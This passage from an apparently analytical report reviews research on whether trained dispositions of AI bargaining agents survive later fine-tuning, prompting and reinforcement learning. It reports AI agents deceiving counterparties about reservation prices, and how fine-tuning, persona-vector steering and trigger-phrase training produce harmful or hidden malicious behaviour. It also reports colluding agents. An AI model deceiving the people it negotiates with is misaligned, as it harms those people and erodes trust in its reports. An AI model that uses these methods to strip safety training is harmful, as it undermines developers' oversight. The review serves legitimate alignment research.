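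Fine-tuning removed this thin layer quickly. When Qi and colleagues trained the safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22% after two training steps, 76% after four and 88% after six. Training changed the first few tokens of the model's answers most. When the researchers penalized changes to the first five tokens more heavily, full training on the same examples raised the rate to only 5%, compared with 89% under ordinary fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the early tokens mattered. Harmless training data had less consistent effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on summaries of conversations raised the Llama model's rate to 23% but left Gemma's at about 2%.

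Developers can extend the trained behaviour further into the answer. The same team fine-tuned the Llama model on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. After that, starting the model's answer with five harmful tokens produced a harmful answer only 3% of the time. Its safety training also held up better when later training used harmless data, but harmful data could still undo it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged method that, between the 20th and 100th tokens of an answer, suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly on average as standard preference training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signals of harmfulness grow clearer as a harmful answer goes on, even when the model keeps writing it. This complicates the original account, because safety training may reach further into the answer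 than the text suggests.

This account implies that a conciliatory bargaining disposition could depend on how the agent opens. An agent that begins by proposing a fair price may go on conceding because its later messages follow from that opening. The caterer could then get a harder agent by fixing the first offer at $1.05, or with very little fine-tuning. The safety experiments most closely resemble a case where the agent refuses in its first turn to bargain in a certain way. Concessions are different because the agent makes a new decision each time the supplier replies, so training can influence many more decisions. A simple test would be to write the hard opening for the agent and see whether its offers soon drift back to the midpoint.

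### Dispositions as part of a character

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code made it express malicious views in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour well outside that task. The usual explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that training on insecure code makes the model more likely to imitate a malicious one, because such a character would write insecure code. The model then also adopts that character's other habits.

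Researchers look for such characters in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A persona vector is a direction in those numbers that corresponds to a trait. To find one, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, prompt the model to show a trait and then its opposite, average the activations in each case, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait.

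Moskvoretskii and colleagues found usable vectors for traits such as "evil" and "sycophantic" after 0.22% of a 7-billion-parameter model's pretraining. Those early vectors still steered the finished assistant. Post-training apparently made some traits less prominent without removing the corresponding directions in the model, so a deployer's training might bring those traits back.

Wang and colleagues argued that these directions cause emergent misalignment. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after training on bad advice and found a feature that also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After training on insecure code had misaligned a model, 35 training steps on correct health advice reduced its misaligned answers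 to 0.5%.

Later work has strengthened this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) repeated the analysis in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature raised misalignment to as much as 62% in well-behaved models and returned misaligned ones almost to normal. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant directions before any misaligned model existed and compared them with random ones. This makes it less likely that the directions are just a by-product of the harmful training.

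The way a training example expresses a trait may matter more than the example's content. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on answers to ordinary questions about health, careers and cars. In one dataset the answers came from an openly evil character, and in another they were merely wrong. The evil character's answers caused much more misalignment and left scores on a general knowledge test almost unchanged. The wrong answers caused almost no misalignment. The second result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding, since both teams used the same kind of bad advice. The size of the models may explain the difference.

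Su and colleagues also trained models on 500 malicious answers that followed a trigger phrase and 500 harmless answers that did not. The malicious character appeared when the phrase was present and stayed near its baseline otherwise. However, their activation measurements show only a correlation with behaviour, and they did not test reinforcement learning.

The evidence closest to bargaining comes from *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), which tested vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5-7B, a small model. Steering the model along these vectors changed how many dollars it shared in economic games. Steering also sometimes changed what the model wrote without changing its choices to match. The same difference between manner and substance complicates tests of bargaining.

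If a conciliatory disposition belongs to a considerate character, it should weaken whenever the deployer's data suggest a different kind of character, even if the data contain no prices. Transcripts full of bluffing and contempt would harden the agent more than transcripts in which a courteous buyer gets the same prices. An agent that learns from them to mislead suppliers about rice might also mislead the caterer about what it paid, so the caterer has its own reasons to choose examples without deception. The trigger experiment also suggests that a retrained agent might bargain hard only under the deployer's usual system prompt and seem conciliatory to a researcher who tests it without that prompt.

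### Returning to pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, proposed that models have "elasticity", a tendency to return to the patterns of pretraining when further training disturbs them. They treat a model as a way of compressing data. A model that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits, but a model of limited size has to trade one dataset off against another. When the model is trained on a new dataset, it loses the least compression overall by doing slightly worse on the huge pretraining set and much worse on the small alignment set.

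Ji and colleagues consider a model trained on pretraining data and then on a much smaller alignment dataset. They prove that as a small third dataset grows, the model's compression of the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as its compression of the pretraining data. Here k is the size of the pretraining data divided by the size of the alignment data. If a developer pretrained a model on 500 billion tokens and then used 50 million tokens of fair bargaining, k would be 10,000. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring, the alignment data, further.

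The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model compresses all three datasets together, whereas a deployer trains on its own data last and usually doesn't show the model the earlier data again. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, an assumption the researchers call their main theoretical limitation.

They tested the idea in two ways. In the first, they saved a model at three points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Training loss was lower for later versions trained on earlier outputs in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). In the second, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of good behaviour, then on up to 2,000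 examples of bad behaviour. The models with more good training behaved better at first, but their behaviour worsened faster during the bad training and ended up worse. Among the Qwen models, which had up to 7 billion parameters, the initial decline was faster in larger models.

The second experiment is more striking, but it trains the models directly towards bad behaviour, so the fall alone does not show that they were returning to pretraining. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison, between the original pretrained model and models that had become misaligned through fine-tuning. On 320 questions about harmful topics, the scores of all seven misaligned models differed significantly from the pretrained model's. Their scores on individual questions correlated only modestly with its scores, at about 0.30 on average. Pretraining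 seems to influence how such models behave without fully determining it, and some tests of other trained values have found no elasticity.

How an elastic model would bargain after further training depends on how people bargain in its pretraining text, which includes ruthless hagglers but also many people who split the difference. Shapira and colleagues found that models usually predicted human choices better before post-training. This suggests that an elastic agent would return to something like ordinary human bargaining, which is not always tough. The habit of splitting the difference might then survive because pretraining supports it, while an unusual skill, such as recognizing the other side's standard of fairness, might fade. Later training could weaken a deployer's hard-bargaining training just as easily.

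Elasticity also implies that almost any further training could weaken the bargaining disposition the developer trained. Suppose the caterer retrains its agent only to format invoices. If elasticity is strong, the agent's bargaining should drift towards its pretraining habits. The character account implies little change, because formatting invoices suggests no particular personality. No bargaining study seems to have made this comparison, although it would take fairly few resources.

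### Stopping before side effects appear

If unwanted changes appear only after a model has learned its new task, a deployer can avoid them by stopping training in time. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested this with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, to control for the damage that any fine-tuning can do. They then asked both copies to complete 240 neutral sentences about topics such as deception, violence and power, and counted a model as misaligned if the insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than the secure-code copy.

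Emergent misalignment was less common than earlier work had suggested. Only two of the 12 public models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs. Three more showed it in one run. For each of these seven runs, the researchers found the last saved version of the model that was not significantly worse than its control. On average, those versions had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. The figure was at least 90% in five runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two.

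OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not provide intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so the researchers instead trained it at 3% of the default learning rate. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. Deployers who retrain a model through a developer's service could use the same approach.

A result of "not significantly worse" doesn't show that a model was unharmed, because a small effect could go unnoticed with 720 answers per model. The researchers also chose the stopping points afterwards, using the same test that defined misalignment. A deployer would have to know in advance which traits to monitor. Some of the stopped models also still gave misaligned answers to adversarial prompts.

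The results were much worse when the training task was closer to the trait. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned on the sentence test, on average 39% of the way through training. No stopping point avoided this while keeping 90% of task performance. Training also made some of these models less truthful on general questions, but this happened later than the misalignment. In four of six cases, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance.

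Zhang and colleagues found a similar limit when training models on risky financial advice. In most of their tests, misalignment rose steadily as the model fitted its training data better. They tried several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, but none produced a model that learned the advice equally well and was clearly better behaved. In that setting, stopping training early mainly means that the model learns less of the task.

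Hard bargaining resembles the medical case more than the coding one, because the task is to concede less. If the caterer stops training once its agent has learned 90% of the tougher style in its transcripts, the agent has probably lost most of its conciliatory disposition, whether or not it has become less honest. Early stopping looks more likely to preserve a fairness-robust disposition. An agent can learn to open at $1.05 and concede slowly without learning to walk away when a supplier appeals to last year's price, provided the transcripts do not teach that too.

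## Experiments with instructions: agents told to bargain harder

A deployer that wants a tougher agent will probably rewrite the system prompt before paying for training. Experiments on prompting are direct evidence about this, because they give instructions to models that developers have already trained. But almost none includes a control without the developer's training, so although they show how much instructions change an agent's bargaining, they rarely show how much the developer's training still contributes.

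### What post-training changes

Shapira and colleagues' comparison of models before and after post-training has something like a control, although it tests how well models predict people's bargaining, not how the models themselves bargain. The researchers used 10,050 decisions people made in several kinds of game. In the bargaining game, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that lost value each round. In the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller took turns naming a price, and either could leave to trade with someone else. In both games, the people were playing against language models without knowing it. The researchers showed each model the dialogue up to a decision, recorded the probability it assigned to accepting, and checked how closely those probabilities matched what people did.

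The version from before post-training predicted better in 75 of 79 comparisons in the bargaining game and 25 of 26 in the negotiation game. This advantage appeared only from the second round onwards, and in the first round the post-trained version predicted better in 61 of 93 bargaining comparisons and 39 of 72 negotiation comparisons. Once players have a history with each other, they retaliate and return favours, and post-training seems to make models worse at anticipating this.

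The earlier version still predicted people better when the researchers gave both versions a persona. With a selfish persona, it won 100 of 106 comparisons across the two games, almost the same as the 101 of 106 it won with the ordinary prompt. With a fairness-minded persona, it won 98 of 102. This is about the closest the evidence comes to a controlled test of whether the effects of post-training survive prompting. But a win records only which version predicted better, so the gap between them could have narrowed without changing the count. A model that predicts people badly may also still bargain hard when a deployer asks it to.

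The study also gives little reason to think that post-training always makes models conciliatory. In games played only once, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41, against 0.28 for the versions before post-training. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other. Post-training apparently moves models towards the textbook answer, which can be a fair split in one game and a betrayal in another. Developers' training therefore changes how models represent bargaining, but these correlations don't show that it made any of them a softer negotiator.

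### Project Deal

In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, in which AI agents bargained for 69 employees who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers shaped each agent's system prompt. One employee wanted an agent that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first", while another wanted colleagues to see them as nice and not as a haggler. The agents then traded on Slack, a workplace chat service, without human intervention.

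Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. One of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. The four markets together produced 782 deals at an average price of about $20.

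The choice of model affected the results. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person than Haiku agents. For the same item, they got $2.68 more as sellers and paid $2.45 less as buyers. Aggressive instructions, which about 41% of participants gave, had no statistically significant effect on any of the three outcomes Anthropic tested.

| Outcome | Effect of aggressive instructions | p-value | Approximate 95% interval | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
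|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −8 to +18 points | +6.6 points |
| Price a seller gets, allowing for the asking price | +$0.95 | 0.275 | −$0.76 to +$2.66 | +$2.68 |
| Price a buyer pays | +$0.56 | 0.778 | −$3.33 to +$4.45 | −$2.45 |

The study's footnotes give p-values for the instructions but no intervals, so the intervals in the table are calculated from the p-values. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the instructions did nothing.) For buyers, a p-value of 0.778 means that the estimate is 0.28 standard errors from zero. Dividing the estimate by 0.28 gives a standard error of about $1.99, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate.

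The units of the effect on sellers' prices are unclear, because Anthropic's footnote gives the effect in dollars but describes a regression on the fraction of the gap between asking price and minimum price that the agent captured. Without an adjustment for asking prices, aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item (p = 0.052). A deployer might count the whole $6 as the result of its instructions, since a high asking price is an ordinary part of hard bargaining. But the smaller, adjusted figure is more relevant to whether the agent itself haggled harder, because the participants had named those asking prices themselves.

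### Why aggression made no measurable difference

The experiment may have been too small to detect an effect. Its interval for buyers includes a saving of $2.45, the amount a buyer gained by having Opus instead of Haiku. Its interval for sellers ends just below the corresponding gain of $2.68. The data are therefore compatible with instructions mattering about as much as the model does, but they rule out very large effects, such as aggressive buyers saving $5 on an average item.

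The four markets provided much less evidence about the effect of instructions than about the effect of models. Anthropic assigned the models at random in two of the markets, and many participants had Opus in one and Haiku in the other, so it could compare the same person's results under both. Each participant's instructions stayed the same in all four markets, so the comparison is between about 28 people who asked their agents to bargain aggressively and about 41 who did not, however many deals those agents made.

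Participants also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for aggression may have differed in other ways. The sellers among them asked for more money for their belongings and may have valued them more highly. The buyers may have wanted more expensive items, which would hide any discount their agents won. Claude read the interviews to decide who had asked for aggression, and the comparison group combined people who had asked for friendliness with people who had no preference. Randomly assigning the instructions would have removed most of these problems.

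Another possibility is that the instructions changed the agents' manner but not their offers. Anthropic cites the agent that bargained as a down-on-his-luck cowboy as evidence that its agents followed instructions well. That agent kept up the accent, but this does not show that an agent told to lowball would have made lower offers. Anthropic published results for sales and prices, but not for opening offers or the size of concessions by type of instruction. Those figures would show whether agents told to be aggressive started out tougher and then gave way, or never bargained differently.

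The explanation most interesting to developers is that Claude has a conciliatory disposition that instructions cannot easily shift. Claude acted for both buyers and sellers, which makes this explanation harder to judge and in one respect less likely. A seller who routinely splits the difference accepts less from a buyer who opens low. If the folding bike's buyer had opened at $40 instead of $55, splitting the difference would have brought the price down from $65 to $57.50. If the habit was as strong as this explanation requires, aggressive buyers should have paid less, unless they did not open lower or the sellers' agents adjusted to low offers.

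Low statistical power is the best-supported of these explanations, because the intervals are wide whether or not the other explanations also hold. Even a precise estimate of zero effect would not have shown that Anthropic's training was the cause, since no agent in the market ran on a Claude model without that training.

### Instructions that did change the outcome

Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with an experiment in which the wording of instructions mattered a great deal. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write prompts for agents that would buy and sell a used Toyota. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, which left $4,000 of surplus to divide. Participants earned a bonus that rose with the surplus their agents captured, and they could test a prompt in simulated negotiations as often as they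 liked before submitting.

The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated for themselves, and much of the variation was linked to who wrote the prompt. The writers' measured characteristics, such as personality and gender, explained about 17% of it, while embeddings (numerical summaries of text, here apparently of the prompts) explained 63%. Better models made little difference, the opposite of what Anthropic found. The participants had money at stake, a single goal and a chance to revise, whereas in Project Deal the instructions came from a short interview that also covered what to buy and sell. A deployer that buys rice every week is more like the used-car traders. Still, the variation could come from poor prompts as well as tough ones, so the experiment shows that outcomes depend on what the principal writes, but not that asking for toughness works.

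A deployer can also change the economic facts in the prompt instead of asking for a bargaining style. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the researchers told both agents how much each side would lose with every extra round of talks. These stated losses explained 90% of the variation in the division of surplus that came from factors the researchers deliberately varied. That is a far stronger effect than any in Project Deal. However, because both agents knew the losses, the counterparty's agent may have given way because it knew its opponent would lose little by waiting. The effect might be weaker if only one side had this information.

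The same study found that models given the same prompt still bargained differently. When models bargained against copies of themselves, the buyer kept 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order stayed the same when the researchers removed the cost of delay and when they let the agents exchange only numbers. But these changes did affect individual models' results. With numbers only, the buyer's share for GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, rose from 42% to 51%. Some tendency evidently persisted through several kinds of prompt, but it might come from any stage of training, and none of the prompts included an instruction to overcome it.

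In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) had six models play 2,700 ultimatum games over $10, with up to five rounds of offers. They told each agent to be greedy, fair or selfless. Based on experiments with people, they expected greedy proposers to open by claiming at least 70% and selfless ones at most 30%. Given a list of strategies from very greedy to very generous, the agents nearly always picked one that matched their instructions. But greedy and selfless agents both made less extreme claims than the researchers expected.

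The researchers suggest that developers' training on human preferences may make models less likely to act out an extreme fully. Agents fell short in both directions, which fits a pull towards equal splits better than general softness, since a merely soft agent would have had no trouble being selfless. Other explanations are possible. The 70% and 30% thresholds are rules of thumb, so an agent that claims 65% counts as insufficiently greedy even though it has clearly followed the instruction. Models may also follow any extreme instruction imperfectly. Testing models without preference training could have separated these possibilities, but the study included none.

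Models also differ in how strongly they respond to the same instruction to be greedy. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) repeated an earlier study of negotiations among several parties. An agent told to be greedy got a higher score for itself, and agreements became rarer when every agent was told to be greedy. The gap between the greedy agent's score and the group's was about 25 points with Qwen2.5-72B and 13 with GPT-4o mini. The same line in a system prompt may therefore override one developer's training much more than another's.

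### Agents told to be disagreeable

The largest effects of instructions come from Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu (2026), in *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* They had pairs of agents negotiate the price of consumer products, with 100 negotiations for each model and condition. Both agents' system prompts began with the same personality description. The disagreeable version described the agent as very unkind, uncooperative, selfish, distrustful, cold, harsh and unsympathetic, and the agreeable version used the opposite adjectives. The table shows the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

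| Model | No personality prompt | Agreeable | Disagreeable | Blunt but neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 71% | 1% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 26% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 60% | 0% | 10% |

With 100 negotiations in each cell, the collapse under the disagreeable prompt is far too large to be chance. For GPT-4o, the 95% interval runs from 28% to 47% without the prompt and from 0% to 5% with it. (The paper gives Claude's rate without a personality prompt as 31% in one table and 40% in another, which does not affect the conclusion.)

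The prompt called the agents "very uncooperative", so they might simply have read it as an order not to agree. To check this, Keluskar and colleagues told other agents to keep making proposals but never accept one, and counted how often agents moved away from their opening offers.

| Model | Moved without a personality prompt | Moved when disagreeable | Moved when told never to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
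| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not given | 36% | 0% |

When told to be disagreeable, GPT-4o stopped accepting offers but revised its own almost as often as before. DeepSeek became much more reluctant to revise its offers, although an order never to accept had not had that effect. Claude never revised its offers under that order, but still did so in about a third of its disagreeable negotiations. Grok-3 reached no deals in any condition, so only its offers are informative. The disagreeable prompt was therefore not equivalent to a ban on accepting for any of these models, and it hardened each of them in a different way. The count of revisions ignores their size, so an agent that moves by one cent scores the same as one that concedes half the gap.

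The wording explains much of the effect. Words like "unkind" and "harsh" may evoke a generally hostile character, as harmful persona prompts do, so the researchers also tried a neutral prompt that described the agents as direct, candid, independent-minded, sceptical of consensus and more interested in efficiency than diplomacy. The share of deals still fell by more than half for every model, even though this prompt didn't mention price or refusal. If the willingness to settle comes from the developer's training, a fairly mild description of a businesslike negotiator removed much of it.

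In Keluskar and colleagues' bargaining experiments, the agreeable prompt roughly doubled the number of deals for GPT-4o and Claude. This contradicts their argument that developers have already trained models to be about as agreeable as they can be, so prompts can only make them less agreeable. Deal rates without any personality prompt were also low compared with the 98.9% in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, so the models may have been less inclined to settle before the disagreeable prompt was added than the label "baseline" would lead readers to assume.

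The study measures how often agents agree, not who gains. Because both agents were disagreeable, it also cannot show what a deployer would earn by sending such an agent against an ordinary one. For the earlier game between hard and conciliatory agents, it supplies only the chance that two hard agents fail to reach a deal, which was 99% or more. At that rate, and with that game's payoffs, no more than about 40% of deployers would choose a hard agent. Many deployers would therefore have good reason not to use the prompt that overrides the disposition most completely.

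Deployers could instead tell agents to be greedy. In the ultimatum games that Yadav and colleagues ran, pairs of greedy agents still reached a deal 94% of the time. The games differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that a conciliatory disposition has at least two parts, which respond to different instructions. Asking for a larger share raises the agent's demands but mostly preserves its tendency to reach a deal, while asking for an uncooperative personality removes that tendency, whatever its effect on the demands.

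*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) studied a negotiation contest at MIT in which entrants wrote the agents' prompts, and scored those prompts for warmth and dominance. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that aggressive agents sometimes won strong terms when they reached a deal but were more likely to end in deadlock, and that warmth was consistently associated with better outcomes. Across 180,000 negotiations, the instructions clearly affected outcomes as well as tone. The angry buyers in *Deal Me Maybe* were also more likely to end in deadlock.

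This weakens Project Deal as evidence of a durable disposition in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 is older than the two models Anthropic used, but it responded to a personality prompt about as strongly as GPT-4o did. The instructions in Project Deal were probably just weaker. Each was one remark in a longer prompt about what to buy and sell, and probably few employees asked for an agent that was cold, distrustful and harsh to their colleagues.

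### Agents that see what pays

A deployer can also make an agent bargain harder without instructing it to. Suppose the caterer's agent keeps a record of its past purchases and reads it before each new one. If the record shows that opening at $1.05 led to lower prices than opening at $1.20, the agent may start opening at the lower price, even though its weights and instructions haven't changed.

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to behave in a certain way, then studied how well that behaviour held up over several rounds as a history of choices and rewards accumulated in the models' prompts. The two training methods were direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL that scores several answers to the same problem against one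 another. They compared the results with the untrained model, which makes it possible to calculate a retained advantage.

One experiment trained models to use a coding tool on mathematics problems and then gave them easy problems that didn't require it. Over five rounds, the DPO model's use of the tool on hard problems fell from 59% to 29%, while the untrained model's fell from 45% to 25%. The gap shrank from 14 points to about 4, so the DPO model retained about 28% of its advantage. That share fluctuated between rounds, reaching 73% after the fourth, so it is only a rough guide. The GRPO model started 12 points above the untrained model but was below it after every round of easy problems.

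Another experiment trained models not to collude. Eight agents each decided whether to join a scheme. Each member's capital grew by 20% if enough agents joined and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had. When the scheme needed four members, 77% of untrained agents colluded, compared with 57% after DPO and 36% after GRPO. All the agents could then see what the others had chosen and earned. When the scheme needed only two or four members, it tended to succeed early, and collusion rose from round to round, even among the trained agents. When it needed six or eight, early failures often reduced collusion almost to zero by the third round.

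Neither experiment involves bargaining, so both are relevant only by analogy. In the caterer's case, the collusion result implies that a conciliatory agent would bargain harder if its early attempts at toughness succeeded and become even more conciliatory if they failed. The developer's training affects how often the agent tries being tough, but what it learns depends on how the suppliers respond. This matches the theory of delegation, in which toughness helps only when the other side yields.

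The third experiment by Han and colleagues did involve bargaining, and the trained behaviour persisted. Eight agents negotiated over a single number, such as a price. Some were assigned to push it up and the others to push it down. In each of six rounds, every agent proposed a value, gave its reasons and scored the other agents' proposals, and the number moved towards the proposals that scored well. An agent counted as breaking its role if its proposal failed to move the number in its side's direction. The researchers used DPO to train a model to stick to its role in 24 scenarios and tested it in 87 others.

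The DPO model rarely broke role, and did so no more often in later rounds than in earlier ones. The untrained Qwen model broke role increasingly often, with most of the increase right after the first round. OpenAI's models tended to stay in role until about the third round and then break role at a faster rate. Agents on a heavily outnumbered side were the most likely to drift towards the majority.

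Han and colleagues conclude that experience quickly wears away trained behaviour, but this experiment, the closest of theirs to negotiation, is an exception. Incentives may explain the difference, since successful colluders gained 20% a round, while a bargaining agent that gave in received only a somewhat better feedback score. The disposition that lasted was also tough rather than conciliatory. The DPO model had learned to hold its side's position under pressure, while the agents without this training became more accommodating as the talks went on. If a deployer trains its agent to be tough, the toughness may survive a run of difficult suppliers, but a deployer that relies on a system prompt may have to check whether the agent is still following it several rounds into a negotiation.

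## Experiments with reinforcement learning: agents trained for their own profit

A deployer that cannot rely on a system prompt can train the agent to bargain hard. Reinforcement learning suits this purpose because the profit from each sale can serve as the reward. Recent experiments with this reward give direct evidence of how far a deployer can change a released model's bargaining. They give only indirect evidence of whether a developer's fairness training would last, because none of them first trained a model to bargain fairly.

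### How the models bargained before training

Miceli-Barone and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of agents before and after training. The bag of rice in this report's caterer example comes from their study. In each round of their game, the buyer and seller simultaneously submit a price and a short message. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the midpoint. Otherwise they try again, and both get nothing if they have not traded after six rounds. For example, a bid of $1.40 against an ask of $1.60 produces no deal, but if the buyer then bids $1.56 and the seller asks $1.50, they trade at $1.53.

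The researchers varied whether both agents knew both reservation prices, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or each knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other side's price knew the range it came from. The buyer's reservation price was always above the seller's, so every failed negotiation wasted some surplus.

Released models did not always split the surplus equally in this game. When only the buyer knew both prices, the seller got 62% to 68%, an advantage like the one described earlier for uninformed buyers. When neither side knew the other's price, buyers got 40% to 53%, depending on the model. The better-informed agents tended to concede to ambitious demands from agents that could not know how ambitious their demands were.

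However, the agents were not fair in what they wrote. GPT-5.2 read the transcripts and rated how honest each agent was about its own reservation price, from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helps the other side against its own interest). A score of 1 means misleading claims that stop short of a lie, and 2 means keeping quiet. When only one agent knew both prices, its average score was between 1.01 and 1.26, depending on the model. In another negotiation, Claude Opus 4.7 was selling a loaf of bread that it could have sold elsewhere for $1.32. It told the buyer it could not go below $2.30, and it got that price.

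Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest overall average, 1.11, although Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to be honest with the other party in a negotiation. So a disposition that a developer intends may be weak even before a deployer tries to remove it.

### Training one side for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off to save computing resources. The reward was the trained agent's share of the surplus, or zero if there was no deal. They used GRPO and a second form of RL called CISPO, which limits the size of updates differently. They trained a buyer and a seller, each in the condition where only that agent had both prices, against the original model, which was not updated. A training run took up to a day on eight high-end chips.

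The table shows how the trained agents changed in the condition they trained in. The price and profit columns give changes as fractions of the surplus, so a change of 0.45 is 45 cents for the bag of rice.

| Trained agent | Change in price when a deal closed | Change in its average profit | Change in its honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer, GRPO | −0.45 | +0.34 | −0.35 |
| Buyer, CISPO | −0.46 | +0.37 | −0.36 |
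| Seller, GRPO | +0.35 | +0.31 | −0.44 |
| Seller, CISPO | +0.47 | +0.18 | −0.72 |

These are large effects. A shift of 0.45 would turn an equal split into one where the trained side keeps 95% of the surplus. The new behavior also carried over to the three conditions the agents had not trained in, where buyers paid 0.12 to 0.31 less and sellers charged 0.33 to 0.49 more.

The CISPO seller pushed its average price past the buyer's limit, to 1.025 on a scale where 0 is the seller's reservation price and 1 is the buyer's. For the rice, that means selling at about $2.03 to a buyer who could get it elsewhere for $2.00. The buyer's average profit fell from 63% of the surplus to slightly below zero. Under the rules of the game, this could happen only if the buyer bid more than its own limit. A stronger model would make such bids less often, and a deployer could block them with a few lines of ordinary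 software.

The CISPO seller got higher prices than the GRPO seller but earned less on average. Its deal rate was 28 percentage points lower than the original model's, while the GRPO seller's was 13 points lower. Both trained sellers appear to have earned less than the original model when they did not know the buyer's limit. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's average profit fell by 0.10 with GRPO and 0.28 with CISPO, although the researchers do not say whether these falls were statistically significant. A deployer that trains its agent in one kind of market and uses it in another could therefore lose money.

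The training included a KL penalty for departing from the original model, and the researchers stress that deception emerged despite it. But the penalty was weak. Its β was 0.001, about a fiftieth of the value at which hard offers and equal splits became equally common in the earlier theoretical example. With that example's reward gap of 0.2, the deployer's side of the calculation (the gap divided by β) would be 200, compared with 3.89 for the developer's head start. The comparison is rough, because the researchers rescaled the rewards and kept the version that scored best on held-out sales. The experiment shows that a penalty this weak does not preserve a model's bargaining habits, but it doesn't show what a strong one would do.

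Ranking the rewards also made the agents bargain harder. The researchers ran 16 negotiations for each sale and replaced the rewards with their ranks, so an improvement of one cent could count as much as one of 50 cents. When they trained the buyer on the original rewards, the price fell by 0.37 to 0.40 rather than about 0.45. The loss of honesty halved under CISPO but hardly changed under GRPO.

### Bland words and hard offers

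The trained agents' offers were hard to predict from their wording. In one comparison, the buyer of a 5 kg bag of salt had a limit of $6.17, and the seller could get $4.52 elsewhere. Before training, both agents wrote about fair prices. The buyer bid its full $6.17, the seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After the buyer and seller had trained together, they still wrote about fair prices that suit everyone, but the buyer opened at $5.50 and the seller at $7.00. They traded in the next round at $6.50, 33 cents above the buyer's limit.

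This example also makes the honesty scores harder to interpret. GPT-5.2 gave the trained seller 0 out of 4, although its opening message contained only a vague wish for a fair price. The judge had access to both reservation prices and the offers, so it may have marked the same pleasant words as dishonest because a harsher price came with them. If so, some of the measured loss of honesty counts the price shift twice. The CISPO results call for caution for another reason. When the buyer was trained, the unchanged seller's honesty score also fell, by 0.10 to 0.12. The buyer's own score fell much more, by 0.36, so training probably still explains most of its decline.

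### Training both sides

In a third version, Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one adapter to play both roles against itself. The adapter learned to bargain harder as a seller than as a buyer, whereas fair bargaining should have settled prices near the midpoint. When neither side knew the other's limit, prices rose by 0.15 with GRPO and 0.23 with CISPO. They rose by about 0.2 when only the buyer knew both limits and hardly moved when only the seller knew them.

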